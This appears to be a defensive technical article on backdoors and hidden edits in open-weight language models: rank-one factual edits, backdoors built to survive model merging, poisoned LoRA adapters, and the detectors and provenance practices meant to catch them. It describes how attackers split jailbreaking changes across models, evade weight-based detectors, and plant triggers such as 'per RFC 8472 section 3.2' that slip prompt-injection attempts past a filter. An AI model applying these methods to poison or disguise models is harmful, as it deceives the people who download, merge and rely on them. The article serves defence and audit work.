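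A user can also learn something about the target of a rank-one edit. ROME changes the layer's output for a key q by u(vᵀq), and the user can recover the directions of u and v from the difference between the original and edited weights. They can then run a long list of names through the original model and find the names whose keys give the largest vᵀq. If the edited subject is on the list, it should be near the top, and the user can ask both models about it. This is a much smaller search than testing random prompts, but it can fail if the attacker used another editing method.

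Subtraction can sometimes reveal an edit in a quantized copy that nobody can rebuild exactly. Suppose rounding has changed a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix by 6.3% of its norm. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, they spread over thousands of directions, and their largest singular value is only about 0.15% of the matrix's norm. A rank-one edit of 1% would have a singular value nearly seven times as large. An attacker could hide the edit from this test by spreading it over many directions.

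The difference doesn't show why someone changed the weights. A correction to an outdated fact and a planted falsehood can have the same size, rank and location, so the user still has to test what the model does. Fine-tuning makes the reason for a change harder to determine because it changes most tensors for legitimate reasons. In the invoice example, subtracting Qwen's original would leave the planted fact mixed with the invoice training. With the stranger's copy, the user could separate the two, but the user may not know that copy exists.

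Without the original model, an auditor cannot find changes by subtracting its weights from those of the suspect model. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a separate neural network to detect fine-tuning and predict which weights it changed. This network halved the error of earlier networks of its kind at locating the changes, but only on small models made for the experiment. It also looks for fine-tuning in general, not deliberately hidden edits.

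## Merging models from untrusted sources

Subtracting an original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version gives a task vector, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Models can be merged by adding several task vectors to one base model, which can combine, for example, a mathematics model and a medical model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, count more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. Each contributor to a merge changes the final weights, and the person doing the merging may know only the contributors' account names and some benchmark scores for their models.

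### What averaging does to a change

If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and Δᵢ for the task vector of the i-th model, the merged model's weights are

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢΔᵢ

where λᵢ is the mixing weight that the user gives to that model. The models must have the same design, and they normally descend from the same base.

Suppose one weight is 0.200 in the base model, 0.230 in a mathematics model, 0.200 in a coding model and 0.194 in a medical model. The three changes from the base are +0.030, 0 and −0.006. Averaging the three models divides each change by three, so the merged weight is 0.200 + (0.030 + 0 − 0.006)/3 = 0.208. The mathematics model now contributes a change of 0.010 instead of 0.030. If that model has a backdoor, the weight changes that create it shrink by the same factor, and the backdoor may become too weak to override the normal answer.

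The mixing weights don't have to add up to one. A user who sets all three to 1 keeps every change at full size, including a malicious one, though the changes may interfere with each other.

Researchers call this plain weighted sum "task arithmetic." Other methods first remove some changes from the task vectors so that they conflict less. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where models push a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. DELLA also drops changes at random, but is more likely to drop small ones than large ones. All of these methods work on the size and direction of changes, and none checks how a change affects the model's answers.

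### Whether an edited fact survives

For a single ROME edit, the formula gives a partial answer. If the other models leave the edited matrix alone, the merged matrix is W + λuvᵀ, and its output for the edited subject's key k is

(W + λuvᵀ)k = Wk + λ(t − Wk)

The layer produces the attacker's chosen output t at a mixing weight λ of 1, but moves only a third of the way there at a weight of one third. Whether that is enough to change the model's answer depends on how far the original model scored the correct answer above the false one. Suppose the original model scores "Neil Armstrong" 4 points above "Yuri Gagarin", and the edited model scores Gagarin 8 points above Armstrong. If the lead changed in proportion to λ, the two names would tie at exactly one third, and any larger mixing weight would produce the false answer. Real networks don't respond so evenly, and the other models in the merge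 may also change the key.

There seems to be no published test of whether one rank-one factual edit, like the one in PoisonGPT, survives an ordinary merge. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which divided 5,000 edits among ten copies of GPT-2 XL. It used AlphaEdit, a later editing method that tries to leave other stored facts untouched. Making all the edits in one model gave a success rate of 97.1%, while averaging the ten copies gave 31.2%. Adding the ten sets of changes at full weight raised the merged model's rate only to 51.2%, and did more damage than averaging to its answers about neighbouring facts.

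These results come from thousands of edits stored in the same few matrices, so they probably make a lone edit at full weight look more fragile than it is. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, showed mathematically that adding changes at full weight gives almost the same result as making all the edits in one model, as long as there are few of them. By their measure, 100 edits take up only about 0.0001% as much room as what the model already stores, so a single edit at full weight would probably survive almost intact. At one-third weight the outcome is uncertain, although *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that facts taught by fine-tuning lost only around 5% of their accuracy in a merge. The missing experiment would need little compute, since it involves one ROME edit, two ordinary fine-tunes and a few mixing weights.

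All of this assumes that only one of the models contains the edit. Suppose the makers of all three models had unknowingly started from a stranger's copy of Qwen with one false fact. Each task vector, measured from the original Qwen, would contain the same edit E, and averaging would give (E + E + E)/3 = E. The merge would dilute the three skills but leave the false fact at full strength. The same would happen if the user took the stranger's copy as the base θ₀.

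### Backdoors built to survive

An attacker who expects merging to dilute a backdoor can prepare for it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary backdoor with one designed for merging. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3-8B, each for a different text classification task, put a backdoor in one copy and merged all three. The trigger was the rare string "MG", which was supposed to make the model print a fixed word instead of answering.

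The ordinary backdoor worked every time before merging, but never after merging with any of the four algorithms. Merging weakened the model's legitimate skills far less. Merging clean models with task arithmetic lowered accuracy on the three tasks by 1.2 to 5.2 points compared with the separate models.

The backdoor designed for merging still worked in 100% of cases after task arithmetic and in 92% to 97% after DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs. The hidden change is meant to be independent of any particular task, so that other models' training is unlikely to cancel it, and strong enough to work at a fraction of its original size. It barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs, so a user with no clean merge for comparison would hardly notice. With task arithmetic, the score on the attacker's own task was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% in a clean merge, and scores on the other two tasks fell by at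 most one point.

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) later tested the same backdoor, Merge Hijacking, by merging four models that wrote free text instead of choosing labels. Its success rate was 0% under each of the four algorithms in their main comparison. They argue that a small disturbance matters more in free text because each word depends on the words before it. The amount of training may also matter. Yuan and colleagues used 500 examples per task and Zhang and colleagues used 20,000, so the honest models in the later test had probably moved further from the base and interfered more. The earlier success rates of 92% to 100% are good evidence that a backdoor can survive merging, but they don't show that this one would survive most merges.

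Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack by preparing the malicious model for many possible merges instead of one. The attacker supplies a single model and doesn't know the algorithm, the mixing weights or the other models. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time across merges with four algorithms. Other versions had no planted trigger but made the merged model easier to talk into harmful answers. Such attempts succeeded 77% of the time with prompts like those the attacker had trained on and 68% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 2% and 27% for clean merges. These merges even included a model trained specifically for safety.

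The attack's assumptions are fairly realistic. Zhang and colleagues cite a Japanese mathematics model made by merging community models from Hugging Face, chosen for their language and reasoning skills. An attacker could target that kind of selection because the malicious models also performed well. They scored about as high as an honest model on the attacker's declared task, and merges that contained them scored slightly higher on average than clean merges. Someone who tried several candidates and kept the one that gave the best merge might well pick the malicious one.

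The attack's success rate on harmful requests fell from 88% to 64% as the number of merged models rose to five. The main tests covered only mixing weights between 0.25 and 0.4 for the attacker's model. Zhang and colleagues consider a weight as low as 0.1 unlikely because the model would contribute too little of its skill. The backdoor still worked 84% of the time when the honest models came from a different checkpoint than the attacker had expected.

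### When every ingredient looks safe

A user might test each model before merging and reject any that misbehaves. Two attacks from 2026 are designed to evade this check by making the harmful behaviour appear only in the merged model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, call their attack TrojanMerge. The attacker starts with a change that would make a model stop refusing harmful requests, then splits it between two models so that neither half does much damage alone. Averaging the two models puts the change back together. Li and colleagues used nine models from three families, altering two in each family and using the third as the base. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

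| Family | Two original models | Two altered models | Merge of originals | Merge of altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 and 8.1 | 26.3 and 29.0 | 1.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 and 1.9 | 23.3 and 3.1 | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 and 21.9 | 23.1 and 26.2 | 24.0 | 85.4 |

Only three of the six altered models are about as safe as the originals, although Li and colleagues describe all six that way. The altered version of Llama 2's chat model answered about 137 of the 520 requests, compared with 16 for the original. The altered models also lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, so a user who compared them with the originals would have good reason to reject them.

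The attack also requires the user to merge two models that both come from the attacker, at similar weights. Someone who picks two popular models from unrelated publishers is unlikely to do this. With a 90/10 split, the Mistral merge answered 47% of the requests instead of 85%. Where Li and colleagues don't state the merge settings, they chose the ones that produced the most harmful answers. The merged model gives harmful answers without any trigger, so running the same 520 requests once would expose it.

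The attack that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 is harder to detect. It needs only one malicious model, which they tested in merges with one or two benign ones. Before merging, the malicious model refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. The merged model answered between 86% and 96% of them when the trigger was present. This held for versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5 with eight or nine billion parameters, and for the merging methods task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

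The malicious model's weights lie just inside the region where a model refuses triggered requests, and the small shift from merging moves them out of it. Chen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that such positions exist and that a model with this kind of backdoor must be close to the region's edge. Ordinary training is unlikely to put a model there by accident, so the attack is difficult to build, but that doesn't make it easier for a user to recognise.

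Chen and colleagues also ran a detector for prompts that contain a trigger. On the malicious model alone, it scored a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 50% to 57% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 94% to 100% on the merged models. That is a strong argument for checking after the merge, but they tested the detector on prompts that contained the real trigger. A user testing the model before release wouldn't know the trigger, so this kind of detector is more useful for monitoring prompts once the model is in service.

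Testing the merged model without the trigger may help show whether it is malicious. In such tests, the malicious Llama merges answered between 8% and 18% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for clean merges. The malicious Qwen merges refused every harmful request until the trigger appeared, so this test would not have detected them.

### Cleaning with more merging

If averaging weakens backdoors, a user could merge a suspect model with several clean ones to weaken any backdoor it contains, as Arora and colleagues proposed in 2024. Chen and colleagues tested this defense against their own attack. The trigger worked 91.7% of the time in a merge of two models, 87.5% with three, 16.7% with four and never with six.

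This defence takes little compute and needs no knowledge of the trigger. But Merge Hijacking still worked every time in a six-model merge, so no particular number of models is safe. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied even greater dilution in image models, merging one backdoored model among ten at a mixing weight of 0.1. They found that combining several backdoors into one made it much more likely to survive. Adding clean models also dilutes the skill the user wanted from the suspect model.

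Pawlak and colleagues also proposed removing a backdoor by subtraction. The defender trains one model with a simple backdoor, triggered for example by a white square in the corner of an image, and a second model in the same way but without the backdoor. The difference between their weights is a task vector for the backdoor. Subtracting this vector from the merged model should also weaken an unknown backdoor, if the two backdoors are similar enough.

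Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that subtraction removes too much, because the weights that carry a backdoor also do useful work. Their method, LFPM, looks at features, the signals inside the network, instead of at the weights alone. It searches for disturbances that act on the network as a trigger would, trains a new model to ignore them, and merges that model with the suspect one. They tested both defences on a merge of six image models, then repeated the test with an attacker who knew how LFPM worked:

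| Defence | Backdoor success | Success after the attacker adapts | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 100.0% | 63.6% |
| Subtraction | 64.2% | 80.1% | 42.9% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 2.4% | 58.7% |

The last column shows results from before the attacker adapted. Subtraction reduced the model's accuracy by a third and left most of the backdoor in place. It did better against another, lighter attack, cutting the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 8.6%, but accuracy still fell by about 20 points. LFPM did well even against the adapted attacker, but Zhu and colleagues designed that attacker, and defences often look best against attacks designed by the same researchers. LFPM also needs clean examples, and they used 10,000 images. They didn't test it on language models, where a trigger can be any word and the answer can be any text.

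Some people subtract a task vector to make a model forget an unwanted skill, and attackers can prepare for this too. *BadTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single task vector that contains two backdoors, one that works when a user adds the vector and one that works when a user subtracts it. Hsu and colleagues report near-perfect success, and they found that the existing defences they tried didn't stop the attack.

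Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against RogueMerge on language models. Limiting the size of each task vector worked best against the backdoor. A moderate limit cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 41% and left the merged model about as capable as a clean merge. A strict limit eliminated the backdoor but reduced average performance to 112% of the base model's, compared with 123% for a clean merge. Zhang and colleagues call this loss prohibitive, which seems too strong for a user with reason to suspect a backdoor. The larger problem is that the strict limit did little against another version of the attack, which makes the model reveal an application's hidden instructions. That version's success rate fell only from 78% to 66%.

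Fine-tuning the malicious model further on clean data left the backdoor 98% effective. Comparing the task vectors didn't expose the malicious one, because it was no more unusual than the benign ones. Testing with harmful prompts can catch the versions that need no trigger, but Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a trigger to those too. Without the trigger, the model's results stayed within 3.5 points of a clean model's, and a leading backdoor scanner missed the attack.

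### How to merge and keep a way back

No defence tested so far removes every kind of backdoor, so users should merge models in a way that makes it easy to remove a backdoored one later.

Before using a model, the user should download a pinned version, compare its hashes with the publisher's, and confirm from the weights that it descends from the stated base. The user should then test the model and its original on the same set of harmful requests and knowledge questions. These tests would have caught most of the TrojanMerge models, but Chen and colleagues' malicious model would have passed the harmful requests perfectly. It also makes sense to prefer models from publishers with a reputation to lose, and to avoid merging two models from the same unknown account.

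The user should also write down exactly what went into the merge, since the parents' names on a model card aren't enough to repeat it. A useful record looks like this, with invented names and shortened identifiers:

```
base       Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct   commit 4d0f1b...
model 1    example-a/maths-7b         commit 91c2e0...   weight 0.4
model 2    example-b/medical-7b       commit c77a15...   weight 0.3
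model 3    example-c/code-7b          commit 08be42...   weight 0.3
method     DARE, drop rate 0.5, random seed 17
software   merging program and version, number format
output     SHA-256 of every merged file
```

The random seed matters because DARE would otherwise drop different weights each time. Someone else can use this record to rebuild the merge and compare it with the published files, tensor by tensor. Without the record, they might recover approximate mixing weights from the merged model, as Bin Adil and Aamir did for Monarch-7B, but not an exact copy.

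Next, the user should test the merged model from the beginning, even if every ingredient passed. The most informative comparison is with the base model and the separate ingredients on the same prompts. If three models each answer 3% of harmful requests and their merge answers 15%, the increase needs explaining, although it may be accidental. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that merging can unintentionally weaken refusals. If the user plans to quantize the merged model, they should test the quantized version too.

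If something looks wrong, the user can rebuild the merge, leaving out a different model each time. With three models this means three more merges, which require only arithmetic. If the bad behaviour disappears when one model is left out, that model is probably involved, even if it behaves well alone. If the change is split between two models, as in TrojanMerge, removing either one stops the behaviour, so the user should discard both.

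Rebuilding a merge requires the original files, so the user should keep copies. For a merge of three seven-billion-parameter models, those models and their base take up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits. Subtracting a suspect model's task vector from the finished merge is a poor substitute for rebuilding. It works approximately for task arithmetic, but with TIES the suspect model also affected which of the other models' changes were kept.

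A rebuilt merge needs testing too. Removing one model from an average of three raises each remaining model's share from a third to a half, and a backdoor that was too weak to work at a third may work at a half.

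## Using adapters from sharing sites

An adapter is easier to remove than one of the models in a merge, because it leaves the base model's files alone. The usual kind is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For each matrix W that it changes, a LoRA file stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then behaves as if the matrix were

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a scaling factor chosen by the adapter's maker. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, while a full update to W would have 16.8 million. A rank-16 adapter that changes all seven large matrices in each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers has about 40 million numbers and takes up about 80 megabytes, compared with 15 gigabytes for the model.

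ROME's edit, uvᵀ, is a rank-one adapter with u as B, vᵀ as A, and both r and α set to 1. Mithril could have published its moon-landing edit as a file of about 41 kilobytes instead of a complete copy of GPT-J.

An attacker could also hide the edit in a useful adapter. Adding u to B as an extra column and vᵀ to A as an extra row gives BA + uvᵀ, apart from the scaling. A rank-16 adapter becomes a rank-17 one that keeps its original skill and adds a false fact. If a rank of 17 looks suspicious, the attacker can drop the least important of the original 16 directions.

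### Why adapters are a weak point

Adapters are cheap to make, so people make many of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a case study in *Customization under Fire* that put the number trained on the image-model site Civitai at 868,069 a month. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* that individuals make most adapters and that no official body vets or certifies them.

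The larger difficulty is that an adapter often has no authoritative original. A user can compare a quantized Qwen model with Qwen's own files, but a hobbyist's adapter for medical questions may exist only in the hobbyist's repository. Subtracting the base model's weights doesn't help either, because the adapter is already a set of changes to those weights, and nothing marks which changes serve the advertised task.

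### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that taught a small Qwen model to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI application. Lelle added poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example contained the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (RFCs are the documents that define internet standards) followed by a hijacking attempt, and was labeled "benign". An attacker who knew the phrase could get any prompt past the resulting filter.

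The table shows how often the phrase made the adapter accept a hijacking attempt. Some figures are averages of three runs and others come from a single run.

| Poisoned examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, the smaller model still labelled 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same share as with a clean adapter. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, so its size did not protect it.

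Results varied widely between runs when the number of poisoned examples was just below what the attack needed. Five examples gave the 7B model a backdoor that worked 3% of the time in one run and 58% in another. This variation matters for an attacker who has slipped examples into someone else's training data and gets only one try, but an attacker who makes the adapter can train several and upload the one that works best.

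Lower rank weakened the attack. With 25 poisoned examples, a rank-8 adapter's backdoor worked only 53% of the time on the smaller model, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32. An attacker could probably make up for this with more poisoned examples. All of these figures come from one small classification task, so the 25-example figure may not hold for a chatbot or a coding model.

### What else sets it off

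A backdoor that responds to more than its exact trigger is easier to find by accident, so Lelle tried other phrases in front of the same hijacking attempts. The results below come from two adapters, one for each base model, both trained with 25 poisoned examples and the same trigger.

| Text before the prompt | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% | 97% |
| Other RFC numbers and sections | 92% | 26% |
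| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Legal citations | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to react to "RFC" and largely ignored the rest of the phrase. The Llama adapter had learned to react to the first word, "per". It accepted about 90% of hijacking attempts that began with those three letters, even when the opening was "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", and about 10% of the others. Lelle doesn't know why the two models learned different parts of the same trigger.

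The effect of another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", spread much less to other phrases. On the Qwen model, the trigger itself worked 79% of the time on average, and close variants worked fairly well, but other kinds of phrases had little effect. A tester therefore can't count on inputs similar to the trigger to activate a backdoor, or know in advance which inputs are similar enough.

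### Adding a backdoor to someone else's adapter

Lelle's attacker trains the adapter and controls its data. Chen, Sun and colleagues showed that an attacker can also add a backdoor to a published adapter without its original training data. They did this to six public adapters, for tasks that included answering medical questions, masking personal information and writing database queries. The altered adapters kept their original skills, and the backdoors worked about as often as those made with earlier methods. In the four adapters where they compared accidental activations, the new backdoors went off by mistake 50% to 70% less often. The attacker can later adjust the backdoor's strength without retraining.

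An attacker could therefore copy a popular adapter and republish it as an improved version that is still as useful as the original. In this case an original exists, but it helps only users who know about it and compare the two files.

### A detector with 100% accuracy

A hub would ideally detect poisoned adapters from their weights alone, since running every adapter takes far more computing power than reading its weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. It assumes that a backdoor is a simple rule, "if you see this, answer that", and that a simple rule concentrates the adapter's changes in a few directions.

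The detector looks at the changes to four attention matrices in one layer and computes five statistics for each, 20 in all. Two measure the size of the change: its largest singular value and its norm. Another looks for unusually extreme entries. The remaining two measure concentration. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values in descending order and πⱼ is the share of σⱼ in their sum, these are

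E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ and H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ

Suppose two adapters each have rank four. The first has singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the second has 13, 1, 1 and 1. The largest value's share of the total, E, is 0.25 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The entropy of the shares, H, is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second. The second adapter looks more suspicious because its singular values are more concentrated. A simple statistical model, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, combines an adapter's 20 numbers into one score.

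Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made a separate detector for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each detector correctly classified 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters that it had not seen before. Because each was tested on only 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. On a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters, a rate that high would flag far too many clean ones to review by hand.

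The test used new adapters, but every poisoned one had one of the same two triggers used in training, "cf" or "Important update:", and the planted answer was apparently a fixed word such as "HACKED". That is about the simplest backdoor possible and probably the easiest to find this way. Lelle's results give a reason to doubt that the approach works on other backdoors. In those adapters, measures of concentration were barely better than chance at separating poisoned from clean, and the size of the changes separated them much better.

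The results also don't show how accurate the detector is at other ranks. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues varied the rank and the layer, they measured how far apart the two groups were, not how many errors the detector made. The groups stayed fairly distinct at ranks 8 and 32 but nearly overlapped in one of the early layers.

Lelle tested whether a threshold carries over, using a simpler statistic: how much the size of the changes varies from matrix to matrix. At rank 16 on the 1.5B model, a threshold on this statistic perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. The same threshold missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file gives its rank, so a hub could set a threshold for each rank. But on the 7B model no threshold worked well. The random numbers that training starts from affected the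 statistic more than the poison did, and the best of 19 statistics caught only nine of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

An attacker who knows about the 20-statistic detector can easily evade it. The detector reads only attention matrices, so a rank-one edit to a down-projection matrix leaves all 20 statistics unchanged. A hub could add statistics for the other matrices, but the attacker could then run the new detector before uploading and retrain the adapter until it passed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that spreading a backdoor over more directions might make it less effective, but they leave the question open. For now, their detector is a reasonable first filter against careless attackers, but a pass is little evidence that a careful attacker hasn't tampered with the adapter.

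### Testing what the adapter does

The alternative to inspecting an adapter's weights is to run it. Lelle put 21 phrases in front of known hijacking attempts and looked for any phrase that made the adapter accept many more of them. This worked perfectly on the 1.5B model, even when the list lacked the exact trigger, as long as it included another RFC reference. With no RFC reference on the list, the test still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged none of the four clean ones. The same threshold also worked on the 7B model and on Llama, where the weight statistics had failed to carry over.

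The test did much worse against the "system override" trigger when no phrase on the list resembled it. The main score was 0.029 for a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned ones, so it did not distinguish them. A second score, the average over all phrases, flagged two of the three. Lelle's task also makes testing unusually easy, because the filter has only two answers and the tester knows which one an attacker would want. Someone testing a chatbot's adapter has to guess the harm as well as the trigger.

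Another approach doesn't require guessing the trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small code-writing model's weights. Some of the fine-tuned versions had a backdoor that sent web requests to the wrong address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions when fine-tuning had changed the weights in every layer, but none of 48 backdoored adapters, partly because half of the summary describes a part of the network that these adapters did not change.

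Bulut then showed the same reader a comparison of outputs from the base model and the adapted model. Both models processed six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a program listed the tokens that the adapter had made at least twice as likely. With this list, the reader flagged 41 of the 48 adapters, although none of the tasks contained the trigger. The wrong address had become more likely even in ordinary answers, but not likely enough for the model to write it, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer would miss the change.

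The evidence for the comparison is limited because the model had only 270 million parameters, the six tasks resembled those the backdoor affected, and the attacker did not try to evade it. An attacker who knew about the comparison could train the adapter to keep those probabilities low when the trigger is absent. But the comparison takes only twelve runs of the model, so a user loses little by trying it.

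### Adapters for image models

People who make pictures with models such as Stable Diffusion use adapters to add a character or a drawing style. They usually find adapters on Civitai, Hugging Face or the Chinese site Liblib, and choose them by sample images, ratings and download counts. The attacks described below are laboratory demonstrations unless noted otherwise.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, made an adapter that drew a car when asked for "a car" but something else, such as a cat, when asked for "a cool car". The attack worked 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training on poisoned pictures worked only 5.4% of the time, because the model represents "car" and "cool car" in nearly the same way, so training on one interferes with training on the other. Poisoning is therefore not always as easy as in Lelle's experiments, although their method overcomes this problem with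 little data or computing power.

Lyu and colleagues also suggest checking an adapter by comparing how the image model represents "car" and "cool car" before and after loading it. The part of the model that processes the prompt turns each phrase into a list of numbers. A clean adapter barely changes how similar the two lists are, but the poisoned one made them much less similar. Processing phrases is much faster than generating images, so a program could try thousands of common adjectives, though it would miss a trigger that isn't an ordinary word.

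Chen, Li and colleagues used the trigger "pwd=234" to unlock sexual images in an adapter that otherwise behaved normally. Another of their adapters added a sports brand's logo to pictures whenever the prompt mentioned sportswear. Users can set an adapter's strength themselves. In most of the tests, the attack rarely worked at half the normal strength but worked more than 90% of the time at full strength. An attacker can offset a half-strength setting by doubling the numbers in the adapter file.

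They then tested Civitai and Liblib by uploading adapters that inserted logos or phishing links. Neither site flagged any of them, and the adapters also worked in the sites' own image generators. They report that both sites screen the preview images that accompany an adapter and compare file hashes to catch reposts of popular work, but that neither examines the weights for hidden behaviour.

This was an experiment, not an incident. Chen, Li and colleagues kept the uploads private and deleted them afterwards, so no user could complain, and they don't claim the adapters would have survived a later scan. They did not try the sexual images on the sites, whose rules forbid them. In a pilot, variants of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within a day, which suggests that an unknown uploader can find at least some users by imitating a well-known adapter.

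The models of real people that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face are a problem, but a visible one, because their uploaders advertised what the models did. It is unclear how often anyone has published an image adapter with a hidden trigger, and checking preview images would not help us find out.

Adapters carry the same file-format risk as whole models, so users should prefer safetensors to pickle here too.

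### Choosing how to use an adapter

The simplest precaution is to keep the adapter in its own file instead of merging it into the base model. Users can then check the base model's hashes at any time and switch the adapter off if something looks wrong. Keeping it separate adds less than 1% to the arithmetic for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16. Users should also load their own pinned copy of the original base model, because some programs download whatever base model is listed in the adapter's configuration file.

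A separate adapter also makes it easy to compare outputs with and without it. With PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, a short program can produce a list like Bulut's:

```python
import torch

with torch.no_grad():
    with model.disable_adapter():
        before = model(**text).logits.float().softmax(-1)
    after = model(**text).logits.float().softmax(-1)

ratio = after.clamp_min(1e-4) / before.clamp_min(1e-4)
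for _, position, token in (ratio >= 2).nonzero().tolist():
    print(position, repr(tokenizer.decode(token)))
```

Here `text` is a tokenized prompt followed by a good answer. A clean adapter will also make many tokens more likely, since that is its purpose. Bulut narrowed the list by keeping only changes that appeared in at least three of the six tasks and by checking how often clean adapters made the same changes. The remaining changes should make sense for the advertised task. For example, an adapter for writing database queries should not make a new web address more likely.

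*LoRango* (2026) describes image adapters that activate hidden behaviour only when used as a pair, so anyone who uses several adapters together should test that exact combination.

A user can also restrict which parts of the model an adapter may change, by rejecting files that change other parts or by deleting those tensors. Allowing changes only to attention matrices would stop the moon-landing edit, which needs a down-projection matrix, but it wouldn't stop a trained backdoor. Bulut's 48 poisoned adapters changed only attention matrices, and every backdoor worked at least 95% of the time. In one of Lelle's adapters, the backdoor depended mainly on the down-projections. Replacing their output in four neighbouring layers with a clean adapter's output reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%. But Lelle needed the trigger to find those layers, and a user who deletes tensors without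 knowing the trigger may damage the adapter's skill and leave the backdoor in place.

For a small task, training a new adapter may take less work than checking a stranger's. Lelle's adapters needed 546 examples and 200 training steps. The user would still need to read the examples, because 25 bad ones were enough to plant a reliable backdoor. But one person can read 546 short prompts in an afternoon.

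## Rebuilding released weights from data and code

Anyone who has the examples and settings behind a small adapter can train it again and compare the result with the published file. Software developers check programs in much the same way with reproducible builds, in which several people compile the same source code on their own machines and compare the hashes of the results. If the hashes match, the publisher didn't secretly add anything to the program. The same check on a language model would expose an edit like PoisonGPT's without anyone having to guess the false fact, because training on the stated data wouldn't produce the edited matrix.

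In 2023 the makers of PoisonGPT considered it practically impossible to train a model twice and get the same weights. The company Gensyn has since built a language model that makes this possible. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.6 billion parameters and whose training steps outsiders can repeat bit for bit on different hardware. Its developers had to plan for this from the start, and training took several times as long as usual.

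### What has to stay the same

Fixing the random seed is not enough. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for people who train models on its processors, treats fixed seeds and bit-for-bit repetition as two separate goals. The table lists what can differ between two runs of the same recipe and how developers can prevent it, based mainly on OPEN-1B:

| Source of difference | What goes wrong | Remedy |
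|---|---|---|
| Data and its order | Many loaders arrange the examples differently when the number of GPUs changes | One numbered sequence of examples for any number of GPUs |
| Random seeds | Different processors turn the same seed into different numbers | Compute each number from the seed and its position |
| Software | Libraries time several routines and choose the fastest | Fix the version and the routine |
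| Hardware | Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them | Follow one convention everywhere |
| Number of machines | Each machine adds up its own share first, so the sums have different parts | Combine the shares in a fixed pattern |
| Order of parallel sums | Thousands of processor threads finish in a different order each time | Fix the order, or add without rounding |

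The last two rows matter because computers round after each addition, which also made quantized files differ between processors. Quantization rounds each weight once, while training repeats its sums over thousands of steps, each starting from the previous step's results.

### How one rounding difference spreads

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect with a small image classifier. They trained it twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three.

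By the end of training, the models were almost equally accurate again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but they were still different models. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with many one-bit changes, the resulting models varied about as much as models with different random starting weights, which disagreed on about 11% of the test images. The results were similar for a small language model.

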